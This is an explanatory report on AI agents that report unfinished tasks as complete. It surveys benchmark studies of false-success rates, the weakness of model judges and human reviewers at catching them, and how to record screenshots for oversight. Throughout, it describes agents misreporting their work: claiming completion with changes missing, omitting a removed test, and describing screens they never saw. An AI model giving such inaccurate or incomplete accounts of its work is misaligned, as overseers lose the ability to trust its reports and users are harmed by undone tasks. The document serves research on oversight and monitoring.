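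It is harder to establish whether the models know that such reports mislead. When the models wrote their reports in OverclaimBench, their input included the record of what they had opened, and they admitted the gap in 19.6% of incomplete runs. Neither fact shows that a model used the record in the other runs, and Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming without reference to intent. They suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, but they didn't test this.

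One of Zhang's cases comes closer to showing that the agent knew what its report left out. The agent noted in its reasoning, "There's one test that I removed", but shortly afterwards its final report listed the integration tests as converted, with a tick, and didn't mention the removal. Testing whether the omission served to mislead anyone would require rerunning the task under changed conditions, as with the lamp.

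AI laboratories have begun to check their own models for false claims about work done, which is a different problem from misdescribing a screen. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards for its Claude 5 models, which document each model's testing and known problems. According to the Opus 5 card, the model can pass on other agents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

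The file test would be even more lenient if someone applied it to screens. A line from a file reaches the model as text, but the model can miss a small label in a screenshot it receives. A screenshot of the right page shows only that the agent had a chance to see the fact.

### Signs an overseer can use

An overseer can check a claim in the agent's report by looking for a screenshot that could have shown it. If the agent reports nine items in the cart but never opened the cart, the claim has no support. A missing or blank screenshot for that step is an equally good reason for doubt, since models can confidently describe images that aren't there.

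An agent's report can mislead as much by leaving something out as by stating something false. In OverclaimBench, Grok-4.6 seldom claimed a complete review, but in 54 of its 82 incomplete runs it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Searching its reports for phrases like "I checked everything" would have missed those runs. Asking the agent for a list of the pages it opened is better, because the overseer can compare the list with the trajectory.

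Sweeping claims are worth checking against how much the agent actually changed or examined. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that had to add a drop-down menu for choosing domains and reported "All changes are in place". It had updated one component, but separate controls for adding and editing entries on the same page still used text boxes.

An overseer can spot two kinds of mismatch by comparing the agent's narration with the screenshots. The agent may say it is clicking one element but click another, or it may report a change in a part of the screen that looks the same before and after. The second mismatch can also occur when a screenshot is taken too early, so it is a reason to look again but not proof that the model misread the screen.

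An account that only repeats the task is weak evidence too. If a user asked for a blue desk lamp, the model could write "The blue desk lamp is in the cart" without looking at anything.

Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between descriptions of real images and of absent ones, so fluent visual detail isn't a sign that the model looked. A detail is useful when the model couldn't have inferred it from the task and someone checks it. For example, if the agent's report includes an order number, the overseer can check it against the confirmation screenshot.

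## Measuring how often a report of success is false

Published rates of false success, in which an agent reports an unfinished task as complete, range from about 2% to about 90%. They vary partly because agents and tasks differ, and partly because researchers divide the number of false successes by different totals. Two figures can therefore look contradictory even when both are correct.

### Three rates that are easy to confuse

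Suppose someone runs an agent many times and checks every outcome against the state. Let $s$ be the share of runs that succeed and $q$ the share of failed runs that the agent reports as successes. If the agent also reports all its real successes as successes, there are three ways to state the problem:

- **Share of failures reported as success:** $q$
- **Share of success reports that are false:** $\dfrac{(1-s)\,q}{s+(1-s)\,q}$
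- **Share of all runs that end in a false success:** $(1-s)\,q$

If an agent succeeds in 800 of 1,000 runs and reports half of its 200 failures as successes, it sends 800 true success reports and 100 false ones, so 11% of its success reports are false. If its success rate rises to 95% and it still reports half its failures as successes, 25 of its 975 success reports are false, or 2.6%.

An overseer who has just read "The item is in the cart" needs the share of success reports that are false, because that is the chance that this report is wrong. A company planning for refunds and rework needs the share of all runs that end in a false report of success. The share of failed runs that are reported as successes is best for comparing how reliably two agents report their failures, since it doesn't depend directly on how often they fail.

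The lowest published figure, 2%, is Zhang's rate of severe misrepresentation in real coding sessions. It is a share of all runs, whereas the 90% figure is a share of failures.

### Agents that work through screens and browsers

In *Beyond Sequential Interaction*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built ParaGUI, a system in which a planning model splits a task among up to five agents, each with its own desktop. They gave it 233 tasks, such as finding the cheapest offer for a phone across several shops. ParaGUI completed 108 and failed 125. In 111 of the failures (89%), it gave a final answer and reported success. In the other 14, it declared failure or ran out of steps. If it also reported success on all 108 completed tasks, then about half of its success reports (111 of 219) were false.

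The design probably contributes to this, because the planner never receives a screenshot and relies entirely on what each agent asserts in a written summary. Yu and colleagues reviewed the failures by hand and attributed 53% of the silent ones to a single agent's mistake at its own screen, and 30% to how the planner divided the work or combined the results. Many of the tasks also ask for information, so a wrong answer counts as a false success. Some people would call that an ordinary error, though the report contains no warning of it.

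In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attempt each of 519 tasks once on a normal website and once with a change, such as a decoy record, a slow network or a forged "Saved" message. A competent user could detect every change and work around it. They scored each run on the data the website stored and ignored what the agent claimed. Six agents read the page as text, and three saw only screenshots. The changes lowered the text-based agents' pass rates by an average of 22.9 percentage points, and lowered people's first-attempt pass rate by 10 points.

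The nine agents failed 3,469 of the altered runs. Yin and colleagues sorted 3,037 of these failures by how they ended, leaving out 432 that mostly stopped without a completion report:

| How the failed run ended | Text-based agents | Screenshot-only agents |
|---|---|---|
| Declared finished with a required change missing | 75% | 42% |
| Stuck, for example repeating one action | 7% | 57% |
| Made the required changes but also altered something it shouldn't have | 18% | under 1% |

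The screenshot-only agents look more candid in this table, but they mostly got stuck before they could report anything. When they did declare a run finished, they had failed 65% to 94% of the time, compared with 54% to 85% for the text-based agents. (Yin and colleagues call this the "false-positive rate", a name that usually belongs to the share of failures reported as success.)

Two of the text-based agents show why one measure isn't enough. The agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro declared almost every run finished, and 54% of those runs had failed. The one running on Claude Opus 4.7 declared only about 65% of its runs finished, and 55% of those had failed. The two agents' completion reports were about equally reliable. But the Opus agent, which passed fewer tasks, falsely reported completion in roughly 36% of all its runs, compared with 54% for the Gemini agent.

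An agent can declare a run finished without claiming success. Of the 1,887 runs that ended with a required change missing, 1,454 had words such as "saved" or "confirmed" in the agent's final reasoning. This count comes from a crude keyword search, which covered the reasoning rather than the message a user would read.

The most damaging change was a forged success response, in which the server appeared to accept a request but changed nothing. The text-based agents failed 70% of these runs. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on a shopping site, received the forged response and declared the task finished at its fifth step. It could have found the error by reopening the order.

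Newer models also falsely report success on harder work. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on 306 engineering tasks, about half through graphical interfaces and half through typed commands. Programs then opened the finished designs and measured them. GPT-5.6 Sol ended 87% of its failed runs by claiming the task was complete, compared with 74% for Claude Opus 5 and 40% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In one run, the model gave a mounting hole a role that didn't match the circuit board it came from, then stated in its final report that all requirements were met.

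The overall scores imply that more than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's completion claims were false, as were more than 40% of Claude Opus 5's. These are minimums, but they don't apply to routine errands, because the tasks are deliberately difficult and the best model scored only 44.7 out of 100.

Some tasks are impossible, and the only right answer is to report failure. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) included a few of these, with obstacles such as missing files and invalid web addresses. The best general-purpose model correctly reported failure on 25% of them. An agent from the automation company UiPath did so on 50%, but it completed less than 5% of the whole benchmark, and Li and colleagues attribute its good result to a tendency to judge tasks incomplete. The percentages are rough, because the scores imply that there were only 12 impossible tasks and the models date from late 2025.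 Still, they show that an agent can look candid by giving up often, so a measure of candour should be reported with a success rate.

### The largest study, of agents that don't read screens

The most detailed study of false success covers agents that use database tools. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Laksh Advani analysed 9,876 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The runs came from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline, retail or telecom customers. A program compared each run's final state with the correct one and found 8,146 successes and 1,730 failures.

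Advani then sorted the failures by searching each closing message for set phrases. Phrases such as "has been processed" or "you're all set" counted as a claim of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human" as an honest failure. Messages that matched both lists or neither were classed as ambiguous. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases.

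Human reviewers agreed with 91.5% of the 200 labels they checked, but the check excluded ambiguous cases. If all of those were false successes too, the share of failures reported as success would rise from 36% to 56%. The labels can also overcount false successes. An agent that truthfully says "your refund has been processed" but doesn't handle the customer's second request fails the task, and the phrase search would probably count its message as a false success.

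The second dataset doesn't require interpreting language, because the agents record either "success" or "fail" in a database. It comes from AppWorld, where coding agents carry out tasks in simulated apps such as payments, email and music. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" every time they reported. In the other two, agents claimed success in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, or 75.8%. Another 1,042 runs of these two designs stopped without recording a status. Including them among the failed runs lowers the share to 49%. The models used, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old.

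Most of these studies publish enough counts to work out all three measures:

| Runs | Failures reported as success | Success reports that are false | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*) | 36% | 7% | 6% |
| AppWorld (same study) | 49% or 76% | 71% | 41% |
| ParaGUI (Yu and colleagues) | 89% | 51% | 48% |
| Altered websites, Gemini 3.1 Pro (Yin and colleagues) | 97% | 54% | 54% |
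| Altered websites, Claude Opus 4.7 (Yin and colleagues) | 52% | 55% | 36% |

The customer-service agents had by far the lowest share of false success reports, mainly because they succeeded in 82% of their runs. Claude Opus 4.7 reported only a somewhat larger share of its failures as successes, but it failed in more than two thirds of its runs, so its success reports were much less reliable.

The rate also varied a lot within the customer-service tasks. Agents reported 45% to 48% of their failures as successes in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom (15 of 442). In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the state independently. That may explain the low rate, because a customer who can look at the phone would soon notice a false claim that it was working. But Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since it rests on one domain that differs from the others in several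 ways. Transfers to a human also count as honest failures, so a domain with many transfers would have a low rate whether or not the customer could check.

### Why model judges missed false successes

Advani also tested whether another model could find the false successes by reading the record of a run. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

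None of the five judge models scored above 0.65 with any of the five prompts. The best score, 0.640, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the agent's closing message was missing from the record. Sonnet scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions, so a lack of information wasn't the main problem. The judges' reliance on confident closing language probably mattered more. Regardless of the outcome, three of them scored runs that used such language 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to "completed" than runs that admitted failure.

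Advani got better results with much simpler software, classifiers trained on word and word-pair counts from runs with known outcomes. The classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks that were not in their training data, and took about a millisecond per run. A judge has to use general knowledge to decide whether an account is believable, while a classifier can learn which phrases went with failure in these particular tasks.

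One comparison in the study is weaker than it looks because false successes are much more common in the judge's runs than in the classifier's. Advani reports that if a reviewer checks the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. The share of runs that are false successes equals the share of runs checked, times the precision, divided by the share of false successes found. With the published precisions of 50% for the classifier and 58% for the judge, this gives about 7% for the classifier's runs and 45% for the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of false successes. Comparing AUROC is fairer to the judge, and the gap is still large.

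The AppWorld comparison has a different flaw, which is that every run in the test was a failure. The best judge scored 0.54 and the classifier 0.95. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, so a judge that correctly answered "no" every time with equal confidence would have scored 0.5. The classifier learned to separate agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure, which anyone could do by reading the status they wrote.

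The customer-service classifier also performs worse in a new domain. When it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, its score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the simplest version back up to between 0.79 and 0.83. Someone who wants to use such a filter on their own agent would therefore need to label some of its runs first. Even then, half of the runs that the classifier flagged at the 10% level were false alarms. Some of its performance may also come from how the labels are defined, because every false success must contain a claim of completion and a true success need not.

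### Whether better models solve the problem

Agents have become much better at using computers. On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the OSWorld desktop tasks, Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of tasks and the best agent system completed 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). If agents keep getting more reliable, false reports of success should become rare on tasks like these, as in the worked example.

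But people also give better agents harder work. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 long tasks with an average of about 27 checkpoints each, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Its strict score counts only tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and its partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed. *OSWorld2.0*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had the best strict score at the time, 20.6%, and a partial score of 54.8%.

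Claude Fable 5.1 has since reached 41.7% strict and 77.9% partial. Steel, which maintains a leaderboard, cautions that the score isn't directly comparable with results under the official settings because Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for that run. OpenAI reports partial scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* ranks Fable 5.1 first, and its leading entries don't include the newer Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

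Claude Fable 5 has scores on both benchmarks, including a strict score of 36.1% on OSWorld 2.0 in figures compiled by the software company Vellum. If it reported half its failures as successes on each, 7.5% of its success reports would be false on OSWorld-Verified and 47% on OSWorld 2.0. The one-half rate is an assumption, because these scores don't show what the agent reported. But a model that misreports its failures at the same rate on both kinds of task could give success reports that are fairly trustworthy on short tasks and close to useless on long ones.

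Failures on long tasks may also be harder to see. Assuming a completed task earns full marks on the partial-credit score, Fable 5.1's failed runs still earned about 62% of the available points on average. A user who opens the result will find most of the work done and may never reach the unfinished part.

A model can reduce false successes by failing less often or by reporting more of its failures, and progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the other. In EngiWorld, the weaker models often ran out of turns, which is an obvious failure, while the two strongest usually finished and reported the work complete. For example, one agent might succeed in 80% of runs and report 40% of its failures as successes. Another might succeed in 90% of runs and report 87% of its failures as successes. The second agent fails half as often but produces more false successes, 87 per 1,000 runs compared with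 80.

There isn't good evidence that more capable models admit a larger share of their failures. Among the customer-service models, the share of failures reported as success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which is built to reason at length before answering. In those runs, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to explain why an action should have worked without checking that it had. Better models probably do reduce false success on any fixed set of tasks, but an overseer shouldn't assume that a new model admits a larger share of its failures until someone has measured it.

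### When the benchmark is wrong

All these rates depend on a program correctly deciding which runs failed. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two AI models reviewed every run, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including every one the models disagreed on.

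They concluded that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 cases the checker rejected a task the agent had completed. In one of these, the agent had to find single-book recommendations among the top ten posts in a books forum, and it correctly listed all five. In another seven cases the task was broken. One was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The error rate for OSWorld was 17.5%, from 57 runs. The human groups agreed with each other on 85.6% of the runs they both reviewed, so some of these judgements are debatable.

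*VeriCUA* (2026) provides similar evidence. Its verifier contradicted OSWorld's label on 57 recorded runs, and an adjudicator that saw neither verdict agreed with the verifier on 37 of them.

Wrongly marking a success as a failure inflates all three measures, because the agent will normally have reported that run as a success. Dong and colleagues found that 10.7% of failures were really successes. At that rate, about 21 of the 200 failures in the 1,000-run example would be successes. If all 21 were among the 100 apparent false successes, the share of success reports that are false would drop from 11% to 8.8%. Broken tasks don't need the same correction, because an agent that claims to have read a nonexistent battery has still made a false report.

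Wrongly rejecting good work matters more as agents improve, because there are more real successes to reject and fewer real failures. Suppose a checker rejects 2% of good work. Over 1,000 tasks, an agent that truly succeeds half the time would have 510 recorded failures, 10 of them wrong. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time would have 69, with 19 of them wrong. If this second agent reported success on all 950 tasks it completed and on 25 of the 50 it failed, a researcher who trusted the checker would count 44 false successes instead of 25.

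Dong and colleagues looked only at failure verdicts, so their audit can't show how often benchmarks pass bad work. *Veritas* (2026) examined the checkers for 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, and confirmed that 27 of them accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Across the benchmarks *Veritas* audited, checkers were too lenient more often than too strict. One checker, for a task about finding active genes, didn't penalize answers for listing genes that didn't belong.

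A checker can rely on the claim it is supposed to test. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a clinical benchmark in which a tool reports writing to a record when it has written nothing, and the grader accepts the tool's message as evidence. Lenient checkers count some false successes as real, so the published rates of false reports could be too low as well as too high. The size of each error is unknown for most benchmarks.

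### Measuring the rate for a particular agent

Because the rates vary so much with the task, a published figure is a poor substitute for measuring the agent in its own job. The measurement is simple, but it takes some work:

1. Write down what counts as complete before looking at any runs, including things the agent must leave unchanged.
2. Draw runs at random from ordinary use. A sample of complaints or suspicious-looking runs will give the wrong rate.
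3. Read each final report and label it as claiming success, admitting failure or unclear. Keep the unclear ones in the count.
4. Check the state without relying on the agent's account, ideally before seeing the label.
5. Count the runs in each combination of label and outcome, and calculate all three measures.

Someone who only needs to know how far to trust a success report can sample success reports alone. That sample can't show how often the agent admits its failures, because it leaves out the failures the agent admitted.

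Small samples leave a lot of room for error. If 5 of 100 success reports turn out to be false, the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%. If none of the 100 is false, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a month would send up to 300 false success reports. Overseers also need to repeat the count after a change of model, prompt or tool layer, since any of these can alter how often the agent fails and how often it reports those failures.

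## Reviewing an agent's account by hand

A person using Magentic-UI, a web agent from Microsoft Research, wanted a Hawaiian pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the person believed it, but the cart held only two. Magentic-UI displays the browser next to the log, so the person could have counted the items in the cart.

The case comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies of how people review this agent's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were already familiar with AI agents.

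### Errors that look like ordinary answers

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time, because people often do other work while an agent runs. Among attempts that didn't time out or hit technical faults, the result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order the pizza, five of ten to list a website's tuna appetizers, and ten of twelve to compare ticket prices. The person and the agent produced these results together, so the counts don't measure the share of agent errors that people missed.

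The ticket task asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of paying for four separate visits. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

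A savings figure looks the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it, so people who look further only when the final answer seems odd can miss a guess. Several participants reviewed answers this way. Participants didn't always check even when they saw a warning sign. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Researchers call this overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong.

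### A reasonable process with a wrong result

Participants also found the full record of steps and screenshots long and repetitive. For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays and asked people to use them to judge finished tasks. Each display came with two wrong answers and one right one.

| Display | What it shows | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average review time |
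|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, joined by arrows | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A written justification with phrases that open screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The Specification display did best, but people also spent the most time with it. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 verdicts, so six verdicts separate the best display from the worst. The tasks also differed between displays, and one set may have been easier. The ranking is therefore only a reasonable guess about which design helps.

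When participants accepted a wrong answer, they most often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable, as in "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Suppose an agent looks up someone's job title by opening the staff directory, finding the person and reading the title. A flowchart of these steps would look the same if the agent mistakenly read the title on the line below.

Looking at the process can still help. One participant caught an error because the agent had to find a review by someone with a child, and the flowchart had no step for checking that. A summary of the process can help reviewers notice a missing step, but it doesn't help much with spotting a step the agent carried out badly. People also struggled without a summary of the process. Some found the Specification display confusing because it separated the evidence from the order of events, and they went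 back to the full record more often than with the other two displays.

All three displays linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted. The researchers also replaced screenshots that the agent had taken before a page loaded. But when several screenshots supported one claim, five participants didn't look at all of them. Six believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

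Some participants stopped looking because they had seen some evidence. One accepted a wrong answer because the display showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". A screenshot can't help with a criterion the reviewer hasn't thought of. For example, the aquarium's price page is only useful to a reviewer who wonders whether residents pay less.

### A better display that made people more confident

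For the third study, the researchers built the checklist and the assumptions into the full record. Clicking a requirement took the reviewer to the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the standard one. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 35 of 48 verdicts with the standard display and 37 of 48 with the new one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole difference came from two right answers that they rejected with the standard display.

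When participants caught a wrong answer, they took an average of 3.8 minutes with the new display instead of 4.5, but with so few participants, the true difference could be zero. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. This second result is the worrying one, because a confident reviewer has little reason to look again.

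The checklist probably contributed. The researchers filled it in by hand and followed the agent's account even where it was false, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick. This was a fair imitation of a product that summarises its own log, but the new display therefore gave reviewers the same asserted evidence in a more convincing form. A checklist filled in from the state might work better, but none of the three studies tried one.

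Nine of the 12 reviewers also checked things that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and some then missed an error elsewhere. Correct arithmetic doesn't make the result reliable if one of the prices is a guess.

It is unclear how well these results apply to other people and agents. The participants knew agents well, and in the third study they could use the browser freely, which led many of them to redo the task. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in ordinary life, so everyday reviewers may catch fewer errors. The runs came from GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but people wouldn't necessarily catch a larger share of those that remain.

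### Checks that could not have found the error

Reviewers can work hard and still miss an error if their checks would give the same result with or without it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed 36 people as each worked on six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and had a silent defect that passed the check in the other two. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

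Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Few of them had skipped the review altogether:

| How far the review got | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required automatic check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
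| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects by other routes.)

The largest drop is between the first two rows. In one task, code that was supposed to total a customer's charges ignored refunds. Testing it with a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the defect, because the total should be zero. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to "check" its work, might not. For someone reviewing a shopping agent, comparing the quantity in the cart with the quantity in the request is closer to the refund test than scrolling through the screenshots, which is more like running the example again.

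People were almost equally confident whether they had found the defect or missed it. Time spent was a better sign. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went on the fixing. People who often delegated work to AI agents were no better at finding defects than people who rarely did. Skill in the programming language did matter, with beginners fixing 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. An overseer who doesn't know the shop, the spreadsheet or the accounting rules is probably in the same position as the beginners.

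Seeing an obvious failure seems to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 results came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive. If the pattern holds, a reliable agent is hard to review because its rare errors follow long runs of good work.

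Participants also fixed more silent defects after seeing how their first three solutions had done, up from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before, but more of them recognised what they found. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but showing reviewers the errors they missed takes little effort and may well help.

### Shortcuts in everyday work

Outside the laboratory, people rarely have time for all this. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who regularly use coding agents. They seldom watched an agent while it worked, and they relied on four shortcuts afterwards:

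- They read the agent's plan and assumed it had followed the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right.
- They skimmed the output, the agent's reasoning or its summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

One developer would skim the agent's summary and conclude that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said". This review checks only whether the agent's account is consistent, not whether it is true. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the most troubling shortcut, because reviewers are least able to notice errors there.

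The developers were careful with some of their work. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. They also tended to give agents small tasks, which made quick reviews more workable. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through.

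Complaints give a rough idea of which errors people eventually discover. *Babysitting AI Agents* drew on 163,487 Reddit posts, in which a language model identified 6,623 descriptions of agents departing from what users expected. Misrepresentation made up 17.3% of these:

| What the agent misrepresented | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Its own actions | 10.3% |
| The environment it was working in | 3.2% |
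| Its tools or abilities | 3.1% |
| Its sources | 0.8% |

In a typical case, an agent reported that it had updated 15 files, and the user later found that one of them hadn't changed. Like the GitHub complaints about tool-layer faults, these posts cover only the errors that someone noticed.

In a survey for the same work, 73 experienced users rated descriptions of such failures. They judged the more serious kinds harder to notice, and rated wrong accounts of the agent's own actions as both serious and hard to notice. These ratings are opinions, and only 14 to 17 people rated each kind. Users who had encountered misrepresentation often responded by checking the agent's work themselves. One participant, whose agent had gone beyond its task, began reviewing the actual changes to files "rather than trusting the agent's summary of what it changed".

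### Reviewing without seeing the screen

Blind people who use agents have the same problem and fewer ways to check. They usually use a screen reader, software that speaks the contents of the screen piece by piece, so they can't glance at a cart to see whether it looks right. *Morae* (2025) describes a one-week study in which four blind and low-vision people could follow a web agent through a numbered text list of its reasoning and actions. The agent was told to add the cheapest sweetened sparkling water to the cart. The shop offered several products, but the agent chose one without asking about preferences. An accurate list of actions can still leave out the options the agent passed over.

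In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) followed eight blind people for three weeks as they gave an agent 1,258 commands in desktop programs. The agent, running on GPT-5, completed 52.5% and partly completed another 34%. When someone asked for custom margins in Word, it wrongly reported that Word had no such option. When someone asked it to save a file as a PDF, it chose the right format but never clicked the final "Save" button, so a list of its steps would look nearly complete.

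The study didn't measure how many of these failures the users noticed. Some participants avoided the risk by keeping banking, passwords and personal documents away from the agent. They also wanted the agent to explain its plans and ask before doing anything hard to undo or verify. "I want it to ask me before clicking something important", one said. Asking first lets the user approve or refuse an action, but the user still needs another way to find out whether it worked.

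Blind people have had years of practice with AI tools that describe photographs, and their methods are useful to anyone who has to rely on a description. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 blind and low-vision people, who described four ways of checking:

- **Known cases:** One person tried a tool in a familiar bar, and it described brands that the bar didn't sell.
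- **Other senses:** A tool described a package as possibly ice pops, but its owner could feel that it was corn on the cob.
- **Other people:** One person asked colleagues whether the staff room really had a vending machine, and it did.
- **Other tools:** Some people ran the same image through a second app or a scanner.

Each of these checks has gaps. Touch doesn't help with a web page, and sighted helpers aren't always around. Comparing two apps may not settle the question, as when one person got "clock" from one and "hat" from the other. Errors were hardest to catch when they sounded plausible. One tool read "10/01" on a work document as a deadline of October 1st, when the date was January 10th.

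Comparing several descriptions has experimental support. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, built a tool that collects nine descriptions of an image, three from each of three models, and points out where they differ. In a test with 15 blind and low-vision people, participants were 4.9 times better at identifying unreliable claims with the tool than with a single description, and they trusted the descriptions less. Magentic-UI's new display instead raised people's confidence. One likely reason is that it rearranged a single account, while the nine descriptions gave people something to compare.

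Disagreement between the descriptions is a good reason to look more closely. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because different models can make the same mistake, and an out-of-date screenshot could make all nine descriptions wrong in the same way. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers matched, but those answers could also have shared a mistake.

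### A procedure for reviewing a run

These findings suggest a way to review a finished run. In the table, "tested" means an experiment compared people who took the step with people who didn't. "Observed" means reviewers who took the step found errors, but nobody had assigned them to take it. "Inferred" means the step follows from how reviews failed.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before reading the report, write down what must be true if the task is done | Inferred | A ready-made checklist didn't help people catch more errors, and no study tried one that reviewers wrote themselves |
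| 2. Look at the result before the log | Inferred | The pizza customer believed the log |
| 3. Find out what the agent guessed, assumed or couldn't find | Observed | Two participants found errors through the list of assumptions |
| 4. For each requirement, choose a check that would come out differently if the claim were false | Observed | This route led to 26 of the 28 fixed defects |
| 5. Open every screenshot behind an important claim | Inferred | Participants skipped some and felt they had been thorough |
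| 6. If you can't inspect the screen, compare several descriptions and follow up the differences | Tested, on images | Blind and low-vision people identified far more unreliable claims |
| 7. Allow "can't tell" as a verdict | Inferred | For some tasks in the second Magentic-UI study, the evidence couldn't settle the answer |
| 8. Keep to the same steps after a run of good results | Inferred | Care seemed to fade after one correct task |

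Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole. It also takes time, so it suits results that would be costly to get wrong.

For the aquarium task, a reviewer would first write down that the answer needs an adult price and a youth price from the official site, for the right day and place of residence. The reviewer would then look for the page where the agent found the youth price. If there isn't one, the price may be an estimate, and the reviewer can look up the actual price before going through the other 30 steps. If the reviewer can't find it either, the verdict is "can't tell", however sensible the agent's process looks.

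## Recording raw observations and showing them to overseers

In the aquarium task, a reviewer can look for the page with the youth price only if software saved an image of it. Whether it did depends on choices the developer made before the run. Those choices also determine what kinds of error a reviewer can find.

### Who takes the picture, and when

The tool layer should save an image of the screen at every step, whether or not the model asks for one. If it saves images only when the model asks to look, a missing image has many possible explanations, so overseers could miss that the agent never checked a claim. If it saves them automatically, a missing image is a fault that someone can investigate.

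Letting the agent pick the evidence causes a similar problem. Some developers ask a coding agent to attach before-and-after screenshots of its work. The images may be genuine, but the agent chooses which page to capture and when, so they won't show a menu it broke on another page.

Each action needs a frame from just before it and at least one from after it. The "before" frame shows what the agent was responding to, such as a form with the wrong date. Without an "after" frame, a click that did nothing looks the same as a click that worked. Two "after" frames are safer than one, because a frame taken immediately can show an error message that soon disappears, and a frame taken once the screen has settled can show that a shopping cart icon has dropped back to 0.

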